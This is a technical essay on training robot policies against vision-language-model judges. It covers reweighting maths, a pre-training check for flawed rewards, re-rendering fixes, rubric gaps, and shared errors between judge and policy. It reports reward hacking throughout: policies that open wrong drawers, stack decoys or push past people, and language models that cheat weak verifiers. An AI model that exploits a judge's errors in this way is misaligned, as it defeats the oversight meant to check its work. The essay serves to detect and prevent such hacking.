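π_β(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z.

Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_β), an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states for language models. The term β log Z is the same for every policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π_β. Training therefore multiplies the probability of each episode by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Some papers, including *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), write β for what is 1/β here.

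Adding up the episodes that share an outcome c, such as a wrong-drawer failure, gives its new probability:

p_β(c) = p₀(c) × E[exp(r/β) | c] / E[exp(r/β)],

where both averages are over the initial policy's episodes. When optimisation is weak, β is large and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The formula then becomes

p_β(c) ≈ p₀(c) [1 + (r̄_c − r̄)/β],

where r̄_c is the average reward of outcome c and r̄ is the average over all episodes. An outcome becomes more frequent if its average reward is higher than the overall average. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the same condition for language models that learn to agree with a user's false beliefs.

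A failure can therefore become more common during training even if the judge scores it below success. Robometer gave wrong-drawer openings an average of 0.61, slightly below the 0.64 for successes, but the average over all episodes was 0.32 because the other failures scored about 0.18. Successes and wrong-drawer openings both scored well above the overall average, so both became more common while the other failures became less common. Luo and colleagues compared each test episode before and after training in runs that started from a different policy, and found that 302 of the other failures had become successes and 189 had become wrong-drawer openings.

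### The same calculation in a corridor

A perfect ranking guarantees little, as an invented example shows. Suppose that, before training, the delivery robot passes people courteously in 20 per cent of episodes and gets blocked in 50 per cent. In the other 30 per cent, it pushes past someone but looks polite on camera. The judge gives courteous passes 0.8, intrusive passes 0.7 and blocked robots 0.2. Every courteous pass scores higher than every failure, so the judge's AUROC is 1.

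The average score is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.47.

Intrusive passes score 0.7, so the rule predicts more of them. With β at 0.2, the weights are

- courteous: 0.2 × exp(0.8/0.2) = 10.9
- blocked: 0.5 × exp(0.2/0.2) = 1.4
- intrusive: 0.3 × exp(0.7/0.2) = 9.9

Dividing each weight by their total of 22.2 gives 49 per cent courteous passes, 6 per cent blocked robots and 45 per cent intrusive passes. The training log looks excellent because the average score has risen to 0.72 and courteous passes have more than doubled, but the robot also pushes past people 50 per cent more often than before.

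The table repeats the calculation for other values of β. Its last two columns show the results if the judge scores intrusive passes at 0.9 instead of 0.7.

| β | Courteous (%) | Blocked (%) | Intrusive (%) | Courteous, if intrusive passes score 0.9 (%) | Intrusive, if they score 0.9 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 23 | 43 | 33 | 23 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 49 | 6 | 45 | 28 | 69 |
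| 0.1 | 64 | under 1 | 35 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.05 | 83 | under 1 | 17 | 8 | 92 |

If intrusive passes score 0.7, strong enough optimisation eventually reduces them. Once few blocked robots remain, the average score rises above 0.7 and only courteous passes still score above it. But the intrusive share does not fall back to 30 per cent until β is about 0.08, and an engineer cannot rely on training to get that far. In the runs that Luo and colleagues measured at intervals, wrong-drawer failures were still increasing at the last measurement.

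If intrusive passes score 0.9, courteous passes increase at first and then fall to 8 per cent, well below where they started. Under strong optimisation, the policy shifts towards the outcome with the highest scores, and averages matter less. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few rare episodes with extreme scores can reverse the direction expected from the averages.

Luo and colleagues observed this second regime too. In one set of experiments, they froze the network that generates the robot's movements and let training choose only among 24 fixed noise patterns fed into it, so the policy could settle on whichever patterns scored highest. In two runs with GRPO, a method that compares episodes within small groups, successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4 out of 64. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53, while Robometer's average score more than doubled. An engineer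 who measures success would at least notice this kind of reward hacking, but could not detect it from the success rate when success and a harmful failure rise together.

Neither β nor the KL distance can be relied on to keep a policy safe. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) warns against using KL distance to compare the amount of optimisation between methods, because a small, well-aimed change to a policy can greatly alter its behaviour. In the drawer experiments, policies trained against Robometer and policies trained on the true signal were nearly the same distance from the initial policy.

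### What a failure competes with

On the drawer task, opening the wrong drawer could replace any other episode, so the right comparison for its score was the overall average. But in another simulated task, the robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lay nearby. The initial policy tended to choose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mostly replaced stacking the target. The right comparison there was between the average scores of decoy stacks and target stacks.

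Robometer gave higher scores when the stacked cube came from the lower of the two positions in the image, whichever cube it was. With the target in the upper position and a nearly red decoy in the lower one, decoy stacks scored 0.67 on average and target stacks 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted before training that decoy stacks would increase, and these rose from 20 to 69 per cent of episodes. They then swapped the two cubes and predicted no increase, and decoy stacks fell from 18 per cent to zero.

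In the swapped case, decoy stacks averaged 0.52, below target stacks at 0.73 but well above the overall average of 0.34. An engineer who compared decoy stacks with the overall average instead of with target stacks would have raised a false alarm.

A third arrangement mixed nearly red decoys with blue ones, with the target back in the upper position. If the policy could have learned a separate preference for each colour, the rule would have predicted more mistakes with the nearly red decoy. But the policy chose one position for both colours, so Luo and colleagues pooled the scores and predicted no increase. As before, training removed every decoy stack. An engineer has to know what the policy can distinguish to apply the rule well.

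### A check before training

The rule leads to a check in four steps:

1. Run the initial policy once on the evaluation episodes.
2. Label each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every episode with the reward under consideration.
4. Flag the reward if the wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the episodes they compete with.

Luo and colleagues applied this test to nine combinations of task, initial policy and reward. An asterisk in the table marks the two predictions they made only after training. The scores for two of the stacking arrangements are averages of the team's results by cube and position.

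| Task | Reward | Average for wrong-object failures | Average for competing episodes | Prediction | Wrong-object rate before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Rise* | 14, 25 |
| Drawer | RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Rise | 14, 26 |
| Drawer | Robometer's training recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Rise | 14, 25 |
| Drawer, different initial policy | Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Rise* | 17, 20 |
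| Drawer | Re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No rise | 14, 16 |
| Stacking, decoy in lower position | Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Rise | 20, 69 |
| Stacking, cubes swapped | Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | No rise | 18, 0 |
| Stacking, two decoy colours | Robometer | 0.45 | 0.67 | No rise | 18, 0 |
| Stacking, decoy in lower position | Re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No rise | 20, 0 |

All nine predictions were correct. In the five flagged cases, the learned reward produced more wrong-object failures than the true signal did, and in the other four it produced no more. The check took between 120 and 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. If no simulator can supply the labels, a person can label the check's episodes by watching the videos.

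The nine cases come from only two tasks, so they are weaker evidence than nine unrelated tests. The size of the change was harder to predict than its direction. Over all eight runs against Robometer, reweighting the initial episodes predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-drawer failures. The actual increases after training were 10.0 and 10.2 points. For a reward that combined Robometer with a trained success classifier, the predicted gain in success was 27.7 points, but the actual gain was 15.5. Reweighting can only change how often existing behaviours occur, whereas training can also create new ones.

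Language models show a similar pattern. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve coding and number puzzles under a weak automatic test, and applied a stricter check to some of the answers that passed. They used the model at the start of each run to calculate whether the training updates would push it towards or away from cheating. The direction correctly predicted whether training would suppress cheating in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 they had registered predictions for in advance. The size of the push did not predict which design would work best.

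A low starting rate of cheating gives little reassurance either. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that a model's initial rate of cheating on coding tasks did not determine when cheating would become dominant. Even with the same initial model, the timing changed with the order of the training problems, the number of attempts at each and the learning rate. A delivery robot that seldom pushes past people at the start may therefore still learn to do so, and the engineer cannot use the check to predict how soon.

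### Repairing the reward by re-rendering

If the check flags a reward, the engineer has to change it. Luo and colleagues did this in simulation without any labels. After each episode, they restored the simulator's state at each of the eight frames and returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position. They then rendered the frames again and sent them to Robometer with the same instruction. In the new frames the upper drawer had never moved, so pulling it could no longer look like progress.

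Re-rendering cut the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Training on the re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points, almost the same result as training on the true signal. On the stacking task, success rose from 19 to 82 per cent and decoy stacks disappeared. On the physical arm, policies trained on the re-rendered reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials, compared with 24.2 per cent for ordinary Robometer training, and succeeded about as often.

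To check whether re-rendering the frames helped by itself, the team also re-rendered them without moving the objects back. Wrong-object failures still rose on both tasks. In the three stacking runs, the policies placed the decoy in 47, 88 and 91 of 128 episodes, up from 26 before training. The improvement therefore came from resetting the objects.

Simpler fixes failed. One rule gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than a millimetre. Of the initial policy's 88 successes, 85 had nudged another drawer at least that far, so they earned no reward under the rule, and successes fell to 25 out of 512. Subtracting the score under "open the top drawer" from the score under the real instruction made the ranking worse, because Robometer did not match the drawer names to the right drawers. A success classifier trained on simulator labels did work. Using it as the reward to train the other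 initial policy raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures, but fitting the classifier took 384 labelled episodes.

Re-rendering removes the credit for moving the wrong object but adds no penalty for it. That matters little for a drawer but a lot for a patient in a corridor. The instruction "take the linen to room 12" does not mention the patient, so the engineer may re-render the scene with the patient back at the starting point. If the robot had forced the patient against the wall, the judge would not see it.

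A corridor version would have to show where the patient would have walked without the robot. The engineer could rerun the same simulated episode without the robot, record everyone's path, and render the robot's original movements among people following those paths. A robot that had made people move out of its way would then appear to drive into someone. Nobody has tested this, and a judge that cannot gauge depth might still miss the collision.

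### Naming failures among people

A simulator can report which drawer moved, but it cannot report which passes a patient would resent. People have to define the kinds of failure, and the result of the check depends on how they do it. In the corridor example, suppose the engineer uses a single label for everything that is not a courteous pass. Blocked robots and intrusive passes together average

(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.8 = 0.39.

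This is below the overall average of 0.47, so a judge that makes intrusive passes 50% more common would still satisfy the check. Detecting the problem requires a separate label for intrusive passes.

Designers are poorly placed to draw up these labels alone. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) analyses 39 everyday interactions with a robot that made coffee. Some participants counted deliberate features as errors, including the tight grip that the designers had chosen so that the robot could hold cups reliably. *RFM-HRI* (2026), a study of robots in medical settings, distinguishes system faults from cases like this, where users experience an error even though the hardware and software are working correctly. An intrusive pass would often be an error of the second kind, so an engineer who looked only for malfunctions would not label it.

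The labels should also reflect how much each failure matters to people. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, cite a navigation study by Garcia and colleagues in which trust fell more when the robot entered someone's personal space than when it stopped abruptly or turned a corner badly. In their own experiment, 54 people solved puzzles with a robot arm that failed on purpose. Trust depended on earlier failures as well as the latest one, and a mixture of different failures reduced it more than the same failure repeated. Someone labelling isolated clips cannot capture these effects, so some of the labels should come from people who have met the robot several times.

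Luo and colleagues checked that their main result held with the limit for a wrong-drawer opening set anywhere from 5 to 40 millimetres. Courtesy is also a matter of degree, so an engineer with human ratings can similarly repeat the check using stricter and more lenient definitions of an intrusive pass.

Some failures may be too rare to assess. If the robot drives between two people in conversation in 2 per cent of episodes, a set of 120 will contain about two or three examples. The staged clips used to test the judge's perception can show what score the behaviour would get. If that score is far above the initial policy's average, the engineer has reason to worry, even though the clips don't show how easily the policy would discover the behaviour.

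### Simulated people and the average score

Both the failures and the average score depend on how the simulated people behave. In Santjoko and colleagues' *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025), which used a hand-designed reward, policies trained among people who made room for the robot succeeded in 99 per cent of episodes when people did so, but collided in about half when people ignored the robot.

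Many teams train with simulated people who never react, a set-up that *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) calls "ghost mode". The initial policy then cannot force anyone to step aside, so that failure never appears in the episodes used to test the reward. Replayed recordings of real pedestrians have the same limitation. Francis and colleagues note that the recorded motion stops being realistic as soon as the robot changes course. Even some simulators with reactive people model the reaction only partly, a limitation that *RANGER* (2026) acknowledges in its own training.

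People who yield too readily cause a different error. Suppose that in the corridor example they step aside so often that four out of five blocked robots get through, and that these count as courteous passes. The shares are then 60 per cent courteous, 10 per cent blocked and 30 per cent intrusive, and the average score is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.71.

Intrusive passes still score 0.7 and are just as common, but 0.7 is now slightly below average, so the check raises no flag. The same judge would fail in a real corridor, where more robots get blocked. As in the audit of reward code, the engineer should therefore use both kinds of simulated people and treat a flag in either setting as a warning.

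It is also unclear which outcomes intrusive passes would replace during training. If the initial policy often gets blocked, training can turn blocked episodes into intrusive ones, and the overall average is the right comparison. If the robot nearly always gets through and only chooses between waiting and squeezing past, intrusive passes should be compared with courteous ones. The judge in the example scores courteous passes higher, so it would pass the test. Running the same encounter many times with different random seeds would show which outcomes replace one another.

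The check is small enough to run with real people, unlike full training. On the physical arm, Luo and colleagues scored videos of the initial policy's 120 trials. Wrong-drawer failures scored 0.59 on average, compared with 0.10 across all trials, so the check also flags Robometer on real footage. In a hospital, researchers could run 120 slow deliveries with an operator ready to stop the robot, observe realistic reactions, and ask people about them. Some of those people would have to put up with a rude robot, so the simulated check should come first.

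## Training without reinforcing false positives

A reward can pass every check on the initial policy's episodes and still fail later, because training produces behaviour that those episodes did not contain. The damage depends on how the training loop responds to the judge's mistakes. The evidence comes from robot arms, video games and language models, and none of the training runs had people moving around a robot.

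### How one mistake becomes a habit

Suppose the delivery robot attempts the same encounter ten times, and training uses GRPO, which compares episodes within small groups. In nine attempts the robot waits behind a patient until time runs out, and the judge scores each one 0. In the tenth, a random variation in its steering sends it through a narrow gap, and the patient has to press against the wall. The judge misses this and scores the pass 1. GRPO converts each score r into an advantage,

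A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

using the mean and standard deviation of the ten scores. Here these are 0.1 and 0.3, so the pushy attempt gets an advantage of 3 and each of the others gets −0.33. The algorithm makes the steering of the tenth attempt more likely and the waiting slightly less likely.

In the next group, perhaps three attempts squeeze past. Each has a smaller advantage, about 1.5, but together they push the policy harder than the single lucky attempt did (4.6 against 3). This combined push keeps growing until half the attempts squeeze past. The judge becomes less accurate even though it has not changed. It judges nine attempts in ten correctly at the start, but only one in ten once nine in ten squeeze past.

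Now suppose the tenth attempt was a courteous pass that the judge wrongly scored 0. All ten scores are equal, so every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. The robot has lost some time, but the next courteous pass may still be scored correctly. A missed success does lasting damage mainly when the judge marks down the same good behaviour every time, such as reversing to let a wheelchair through, and rewards something else.

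A trick can also spread from one situation to another. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied this in language models, which use the same parameters for every prompt. When a checking program wrongly accepted the same answer on many prompts, training made that answer more common. Giving each prompt its own copy of the model removed the effect. Roughly, the answer spreads if it passes more often than the model's answers do on average. By analogy, a manoeuvre that the judge wrongly accepts only beside one dark doorway may disappear because it fails everywhere else, but one that it wrongly accepts all along the corridor will probably spread. The risk is greatest early in training, when few other attempts succeed.

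### Why false positives usually do more harm

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, gave this asymmetry a theoretical basis and tested it in games. They treat the judge's reward as an estimate of the most reward an agent could still collect from its current state. A missed success makes the estimate too low, and a false positive makes it too high. In their analysis, the bias the judge can add to learning has a fixed limit when it underestimates, but not when it overestimates.

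To test this without the other faults of a real judge, the experiment used a judge built from the game's internal state, with errors introduced in two ways. One version left out a random share of the true rewards. The other added rewards in irrelevant states, each a tenth the size of a true reward and available only once. The agents' final scores fell further with the added rewards than with the missing ones.

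Real VLM judges of that period could make agents perform worse than having no judge. In Minigrid, a grid world with long sequences of instructions, an agent scored 24.9 when trained without a VLM, but 12.4 and 19.4 with two different VLM-based rewards added. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents received rewards even for falling off cliffs. These judges measured similarity between embeddings, as CLIP does. They also gave high scores to video clips played backwards and to instructions with "do not" added.

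As a remedy, Huang and colleagues used a reward that the agent can collect only once per instruction:

R = max(1[p ≥ q] − f, 0).

Here p is the similarity between the agent's behaviour and the instruction, and q is a threshold that about 90 per cent of genuine matches pass. The term f is the instruction's share of all matches in the previous round of training, so the reward shrinks for an instruction that the judge reports suspiciously often. With this change, the weaker of the two VLM rewards rose from 12.4 to 37.5 in Minigrid. In Crafter, a survival game, it fell from 9.4 to 8.0, because f penalises repetition and the agent has to repeat actions such as drinking. Without f, the score rose to 10.7. A delivery robot also has to give way repeatedly, so a corridor reward could be given once per encounter, without f.

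### Rewriting the judge's instruction

Newer VLMs cause the same problem as the judges in those games, which are long out of date. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* trained a simulated arm on a nut-assembly task, with Qwen3-VL deciding whether each attempt had succeeded. The VLM often reported success while the arm was still picking up the nut. In five training runs, the policy collected more and more of this reward without completing the task.

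The paper's method, Demo2Reward, keeps the VLM as it is and rewrites the instruction that it receives. It needs three to ten demonstrations, with a label at each moment for whether the task is complete. The program cuts every demonstration into clips that start at the beginning and stop at successive moments, so most clips show an unfinished task. A second VLM receives a demonstration, the current instruction and some of the judge's mistakes, and proposes a new instruction. The program keeps the proposal if it improves

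O = TNR + 0.01 × TPR,

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts. After 100 proposals, the best instruction stays fixed for the whole of policy training.

Because the weight is small, a false positive lowers the score far more than a missed success does. But a useless instruction that makes the judge reject everything also scores 1.00, barely below the 1.01 for a perfect one. The team therefore ran several searches from different starting points and kept the best result. On a task of picking up and placing a can, the judge accepted 26 per cent of clips of unfinished attempts and all clips of finished ones when given the original instruction. With the new instruction, it accepted none of the unfinished attempts and 69 per cent of the finished ones.

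One of the odder new instructions describes a blue stick as red, apparently because that matches how the VLM represents the scene. Such wording may stop working when the lighting or camera changes, a kind of overfitting the paper warns about.

The rewritten instructions still raised the policies' success rates by up to 40 per cent on four simulated tasks, and on one of them the policy did nearly as well as with the true reward. When a physical arm had to put a lid on a pot, success after about 100 episodes was 20 per cent higher than with the original instruction and about the same as with a hand-defined success test. The physical experiment covered a single task with three training runs.

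All the unfinished clips come from good demonstrations, so the search trains the judge to recognise when a task is unfinished, but not to detect bad conduct along the way. To train it for a robot in a corridor, the engineer would have to add rude episodes, such as the clips staged to test the judge's perception, but nobody has tried this yet.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

Lee and colleagues compared 22 VLMs on 2,831 episodes from 14 kinds of real robot, after a person had checked every label. Each model watched an episode and scored its progress from 1 to 5. They measured mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's score and the correct one.

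| Model | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B, trained by the team | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before the team's training | 0.89 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, in last place | 1.61 |

These models date from 2025 or just after, so the ranking is little help in comparing today's models. It is more useful to know that each model's error varied widely across robot datasets, from 0.21 to 1.37 for GPT-5 and from 0.10 to 1.39 for RoboReward 8B. A model's average error on other people's robots therefore poorly predicts its error on one's own.

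In three examples of such errors, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model specialised for robots, described the scene correctly but got the decisive event wrong. In the first, a gripper missed the handle and ended up beside a closed drawer, but the model gave the episode 5 out of 5. When asked to describe the video, it said that the fingers had closed around the handle and pulled. In the second, the robot opened the drawer, but the model gave it 2. In the third, the model gave the robot 5 for placing a toy monkey on a towel, although the robot was still holding the toy above the towel when the video ended.

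Training a real arm with this model's scores raised success at moving the monkey only from 5 to 10 per cent, and success at opening the drawer from 10 to 45 per cent. The same policy reached 50 and 80 per cent when trained with RoboReward's scores. More accurate judges also produced better policies in simulation, with a correlation of 0.83.

Accuracy therefore helps, but this measure counts a failure scored 5 the same as a success scored 1, although scoring a failure as 5 does more harm in training. The top model in the table is also among those that made wrong-drawer failures more common in *CriticHack*. An engineer should report the two kinds of error separately.

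Training the judge on more kinds of failure seems to help. For *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) inserted random actions into simulated demonstrations and reversed parts of real videos, then trained a model to explain at every step whether the robot was getting closer to its goal. Robots that began with random movements and had no other reward learned 24 of 40 manipulation tasks from this judge. They learned fewer than ten with each of the other judges tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and often found behaviour that scored highly without doing the task.

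### Stronger verifiers and incomplete rubrics

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside robotics, separates the judge's errors from errors in what the engineer asked it to check. The researchers trained VLMs of four sizes to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. When the reward scored only the form of the response and favoured refusals, the smallest model hacked it in 43 per cent of its responses and the largest in 18 per cent. Even the largest model gave worse responses than before training in 55 per cent of cases. Checking the response against a reference answer cut the hacking rate to 26 per cent for the smallest model and 12 per cent for the largest.

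The team then added a reward for citing visual evidence. When a keyword search checked the evidence, hacking increased at every model size, because a response could earn the reward by naming objects without describing them correctly. When a VLM checked the evidence on questions about charts, hacking fell from 10.0 to 8.5 per cent. The two checks ran on different tasks, so the checker may not explain the whole difference. Another limitation is that a larger model from the same family as the trained models classified responses as hacking. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that adding a simple detector to a social reward is harmless.

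Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model on medical and scientific questions. The reward came from a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for each question, and a second model, the verifier, judged which criteria an answer met. At regular checkpoints, the team calculated the weighted share of criteria the verifier had newly credited since the last checkpoint that all three models on a stronger panel rejected.

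| Verifier | Medicine: new credits that the panel rejected | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 39 per cent at first, 65 at the end | 63, then 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15 to 21 per cent, no upward trend | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

Before training, only about 10 per cent of the weak verifier's judgements on medical answers were false positives. That figure covers all criteria and the table covers only new credits, so the two are not directly comparable. They are still consistent with the ten attempts in the corridor, where training steered the policy towards the cases that the judge got wrong. Both verifiers credited answers that met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or were only on the right topic. The strong verifier made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

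Better verification did not stop the trained model from improving on the rubric while getting worse in other ways. With the strong verifier on medical questions, panel judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 86 per cent of questions, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the untrained model's answer on 78 per cent. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less accurate and less relevant. About 90 per cent of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9 per cent to things it should avoid or get right. The study does not prove that this imbalance caused the decline, and all its judges were models.

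### A written list of social norms

A list of norms that a VLM uses to score a robot is a rubric, so the VLM can make the same three kinds of mistake as the verifier. In a corridor, a robot may get credit for "slows down and leaves room" when it only slows down, for "lets the patient go first" when the patient happens to be ahead, or for yielding when it has frozen in a doorway. A better VLM should make fewer of these mistakes.

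Even a flawless judge can give a higher reward to a robot that forces people aside if the list puts too little weight on avoiding this. Suppose the list has four things to do, each with a weight of 2: slow down near people, pass on the right, announce itself and deliver the linen. It has one thing to avoid, forcing someone to step aside, with a weight of 1. Mahmoud and colleagues define the reward as the weight of the good things done plus the weight of the bad things avoided, divided by the total weight. A robot that does all four good things but forces a patient aside scores 8/9, or 0.89. A robot that does everything right except announce itself scores 7/9, or 0.78. The second robot scores higher only if forcing someone aside has a weight above 2, the weight it loses by not announcing itself.

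Adjusting the weights does not help when the rubric omits a norm. If the rubric does not mention following people, a robot can trail one patient down the ward, announcing itself politely, and get full marks. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, which makes it harder for a language model to settle on a fixed template but does not add missing criteria. The comparison without a rubric transfers better to robots. At intervals, the engineer shows a judge the same encounter with the initial and the trained policy, and asks which robot it would be better to meet, without supplying the rubric. If the trained robot wins with the rubric and loses without it, the rubric probably omits something. A VLM may misread both versions, so people should judge some of the pairs.

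### The missing social experiment

A search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no experiment that trained a robot against a VLM's social scores and then asked people to rate the result. One may exist elsewhere, but the nearest studies each lack part of it:

- Xiao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *E-SocialNav*, tuned a small language model for navigation on pairs of better and worse answers. They measured how closely its answers matched human annotations and whether it chose the right action.
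- *Social-LLaVA* (2025) did use human judges, fifteen of them, who scored answers to 50 questions about social scenes. The model learned from human annotations, so no policy had been optimised against a VLM's score.
- Kawabata and colleagues and Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning, but their rewards came from text similarity and from rules, and they reported computed measures.
- Song and colleagues collected ratings from people who had met their VLM-guided robot, but the robot did not learn from the VLM.

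The drawer experiments in *CriticHack* suggest a way to fill the gap. A team would train some policies on the VLM's social score and others on a readable reward that uses no VLM, with the same initial policy and training budget. People who did not know which policy they were meeting would then rate both kinds and the initial policy. Until this is done, any claim that training on social scores improves or damages a robot's manners is based on analogy.

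### Choices during training

A dense reward, given at every step, usually speeds up learning, which matters most for a robot learning from scratch. It also gives the policy more chances to exploit an error. Schroeder and colleagues reward the robot for its current level of progress, so a robot that the judge mistakes for nearly finished keeps earning a high reward for as long as it stays there. Rewarding only increases in progress would remove this incentive. They tried such a reward and found that the simpler version was good enough for manipulation, but with the simpler version a corridor robot could loiter beside a patient to keep earning reward. A sparse reward, given at the end of an episode, needs one query and can take the whole video into account, but the policy learns more slowly from it. One graded score per encounter seems a reasonable compromise for teaching manners.

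Liang and colleagues stop an episode as soon as their judge model puts the probability of success above 0.6. This saves robot time and spares a person from watching, but the judge checks repeatedly and a single false positive ends the episode. If it checks a failed delivery 60 times, with an independent 2 per cent chance of a false positive at each check, the episode ends as a success 70 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98⁶⁰). Real errors are seldom independent, and they can make the judge stop failures more often than successes. On the drawer task, *CriticHack* found that this test stopped 89 per cent of wrong-drawer failures and 73 per cent of successes. The recording also stops, so nobody sees what the robot would have done next. A signal from outside the judge, such as a sensor on the linen shelf, is a safer trigger. Where none exists, the engineer can require several positive checks in a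 row and keep recording afterwards.

A strong KL penalty keeps the policy close to the behaviour on which the engineer tested the judge. It slows good and bad changes alike, so its main benefit is extra time to inspect checkpoints. The training algorithm also affects the pace of change. Yao and colleagues ran a stress test in which one stock phrase earned 5 points and every other answer lost 1. Hacking rates were 48 to 53 per cent with GRPO and 67 to 68 per cent with RLOO, which passes extreme scores on to the policy more directly. The ranking of a third algorithm changed with model size, so these results may not carry over to a robot.

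**Retraining the judge.** A judge trained before the run has no examples of tricks that the policy finds later. Failure examples make a large difference. When Lee and colleagues left out the ones they had constructed, their smaller model's error rose from 0.85 to 1.45. New labels have to come from people or a simulator's records, because a judge trained on its own labels will learn to repeat its mistakes. Retraining also changes the scale of the reward, so the engineer should do it between rounds of policy training and rescore a fixed set of old episodes with both versions of the judge. Otherwise, a jump in the score could be mistaken for progress by the policy.

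Some signs of reward hacking appear in the logs or in a small number of labelled episodes. In the most direct test, Yao and colleagues compare the hacking rate across all responses with the rate among responses that earned a higher reward than the starting model's. Suppose people judge 20 per cent of the trained robot's passes intrusive, but 35 per cent of the passes that score higher than the starting model's did in the same encounter. The reward gains then come disproportionately from intrusive passes.

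| Warning sign | What may be happening | Next step | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are more common among episodes whose score rose | Training rewards new failures | Stop, and label the kinds of failure | Yao and colleagues |
| High-scoring episodes look more and more alike | The policy has settled on one trick | Watch the top-scoring episodes from several encounters | Yao and colleagues |
| Scores for things to do rise, scores for things to avoid stay flat | The policy is satisfying the list | Compare episodes without the list | Mahmoud and colleagues |
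| Judge-triggered endings come earlier and earlier | The robot has found a false success | Watch the seconds after the trigger | Inference |
| Progress stays high while the robot stands still | A dense reward keeps paying for one misreading | Pay for changes in progress | Inference |

The engineer can test these alarms by introducing a deliberate fault. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a language-model verifier to study how hacking starts and whether it can be detected from the training record. For a corridor robot, the engineer might add a small bonus for every spoken announcement in a short simulated run. If the robot starts making too many announcements and none of the alarms goes off, they would probably miss an accidental fault too.

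## Finding errors shared by judge and policy

Most of those alarms depend on someone who can tell when the judge is wrong. A second model can check the judge more cheaply than people can, but only if it makes different mistakes. When both models make the same mistake on the same case (a shared error), their agreement hides it. Most of the measurements below come from language models answering written questions. The new robot evidence comes from conversations and descriptions of street scenes, and none of it involved training a policy against a judge.

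### Three causes of apparent collusion

Three different things can cause a judge to keep approving a policy's bad behaviour. People sometimes call this collusion, but none of the three requires a model to intend anything.

Sometimes the same model is both policy and judge. Suppose a VLM steers the delivery robot and also scores its passes. If it mistakes a 40-centimetre gap for a one-metre gap, it will steer the robot through and then approve the bad pass because of the same error.

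Different models can also share training data or a base model. Robometer and RoboReward both started from Qwen3-VL and were trained to recognise failure partly on videos paired with the wrong instruction. Both encouraged wrong-drawer failures, so an engineer who trained a policy with one and checked it with the other would have had little warning. The drawer experiments don't show whether the shared fault came from the base model, the similar training data or something else.

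Finally, a policy can adapt to a fixed judge even when the two have nothing in common. For example, Schroeder and colleagues trained robots starting from random movements, and the robots found behaviour that GPT-5 overrated.

| Cause | Comparison that would reveal it | First thing to change |
|---|---|---|
| One model acts and judges | Let two models each drive a robot and each judge both robots | The model that judges |
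| Common training data or ancestry | Correlate the models' errors on clips that people have labelled | The sensor that one of them uses |
| Policy adapts to a fixed judge | Count the judge's false positives before and after training | The judge's training data, using new human labels |

In the first comparison, model A might give its own robot 4.5 and model B's robot 4.0, while B gives A's robot 4.1 and its own 4.3. A puts its own robot ahead by 0.5, and B puts its own ahead by 0.2. Two judges measuring the same quality would agree on the difference between the robots, so this 0.7-point disagreement reflects favouritism or some other bias. Human ratings are needed to determine how much of it comes from each model. If people rate both robots equally, A is responsible for 0.5 points and B for 0.2.

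### A robot that rates its own conversations

In *Human-Robot Interaction Conversational User Enjoyment Scale (HRI CUES)*, Irfan, Miniota and colleagues (2024) recorded 25 older adults as each talked in Swedish for about seven minutes with Furhat, a robot with an animated face. GPT-3.5 generated the robot's replies. Afterwards, participants rated on a five-point scale how satisfying, fun, interesting and strange the conversation had been.

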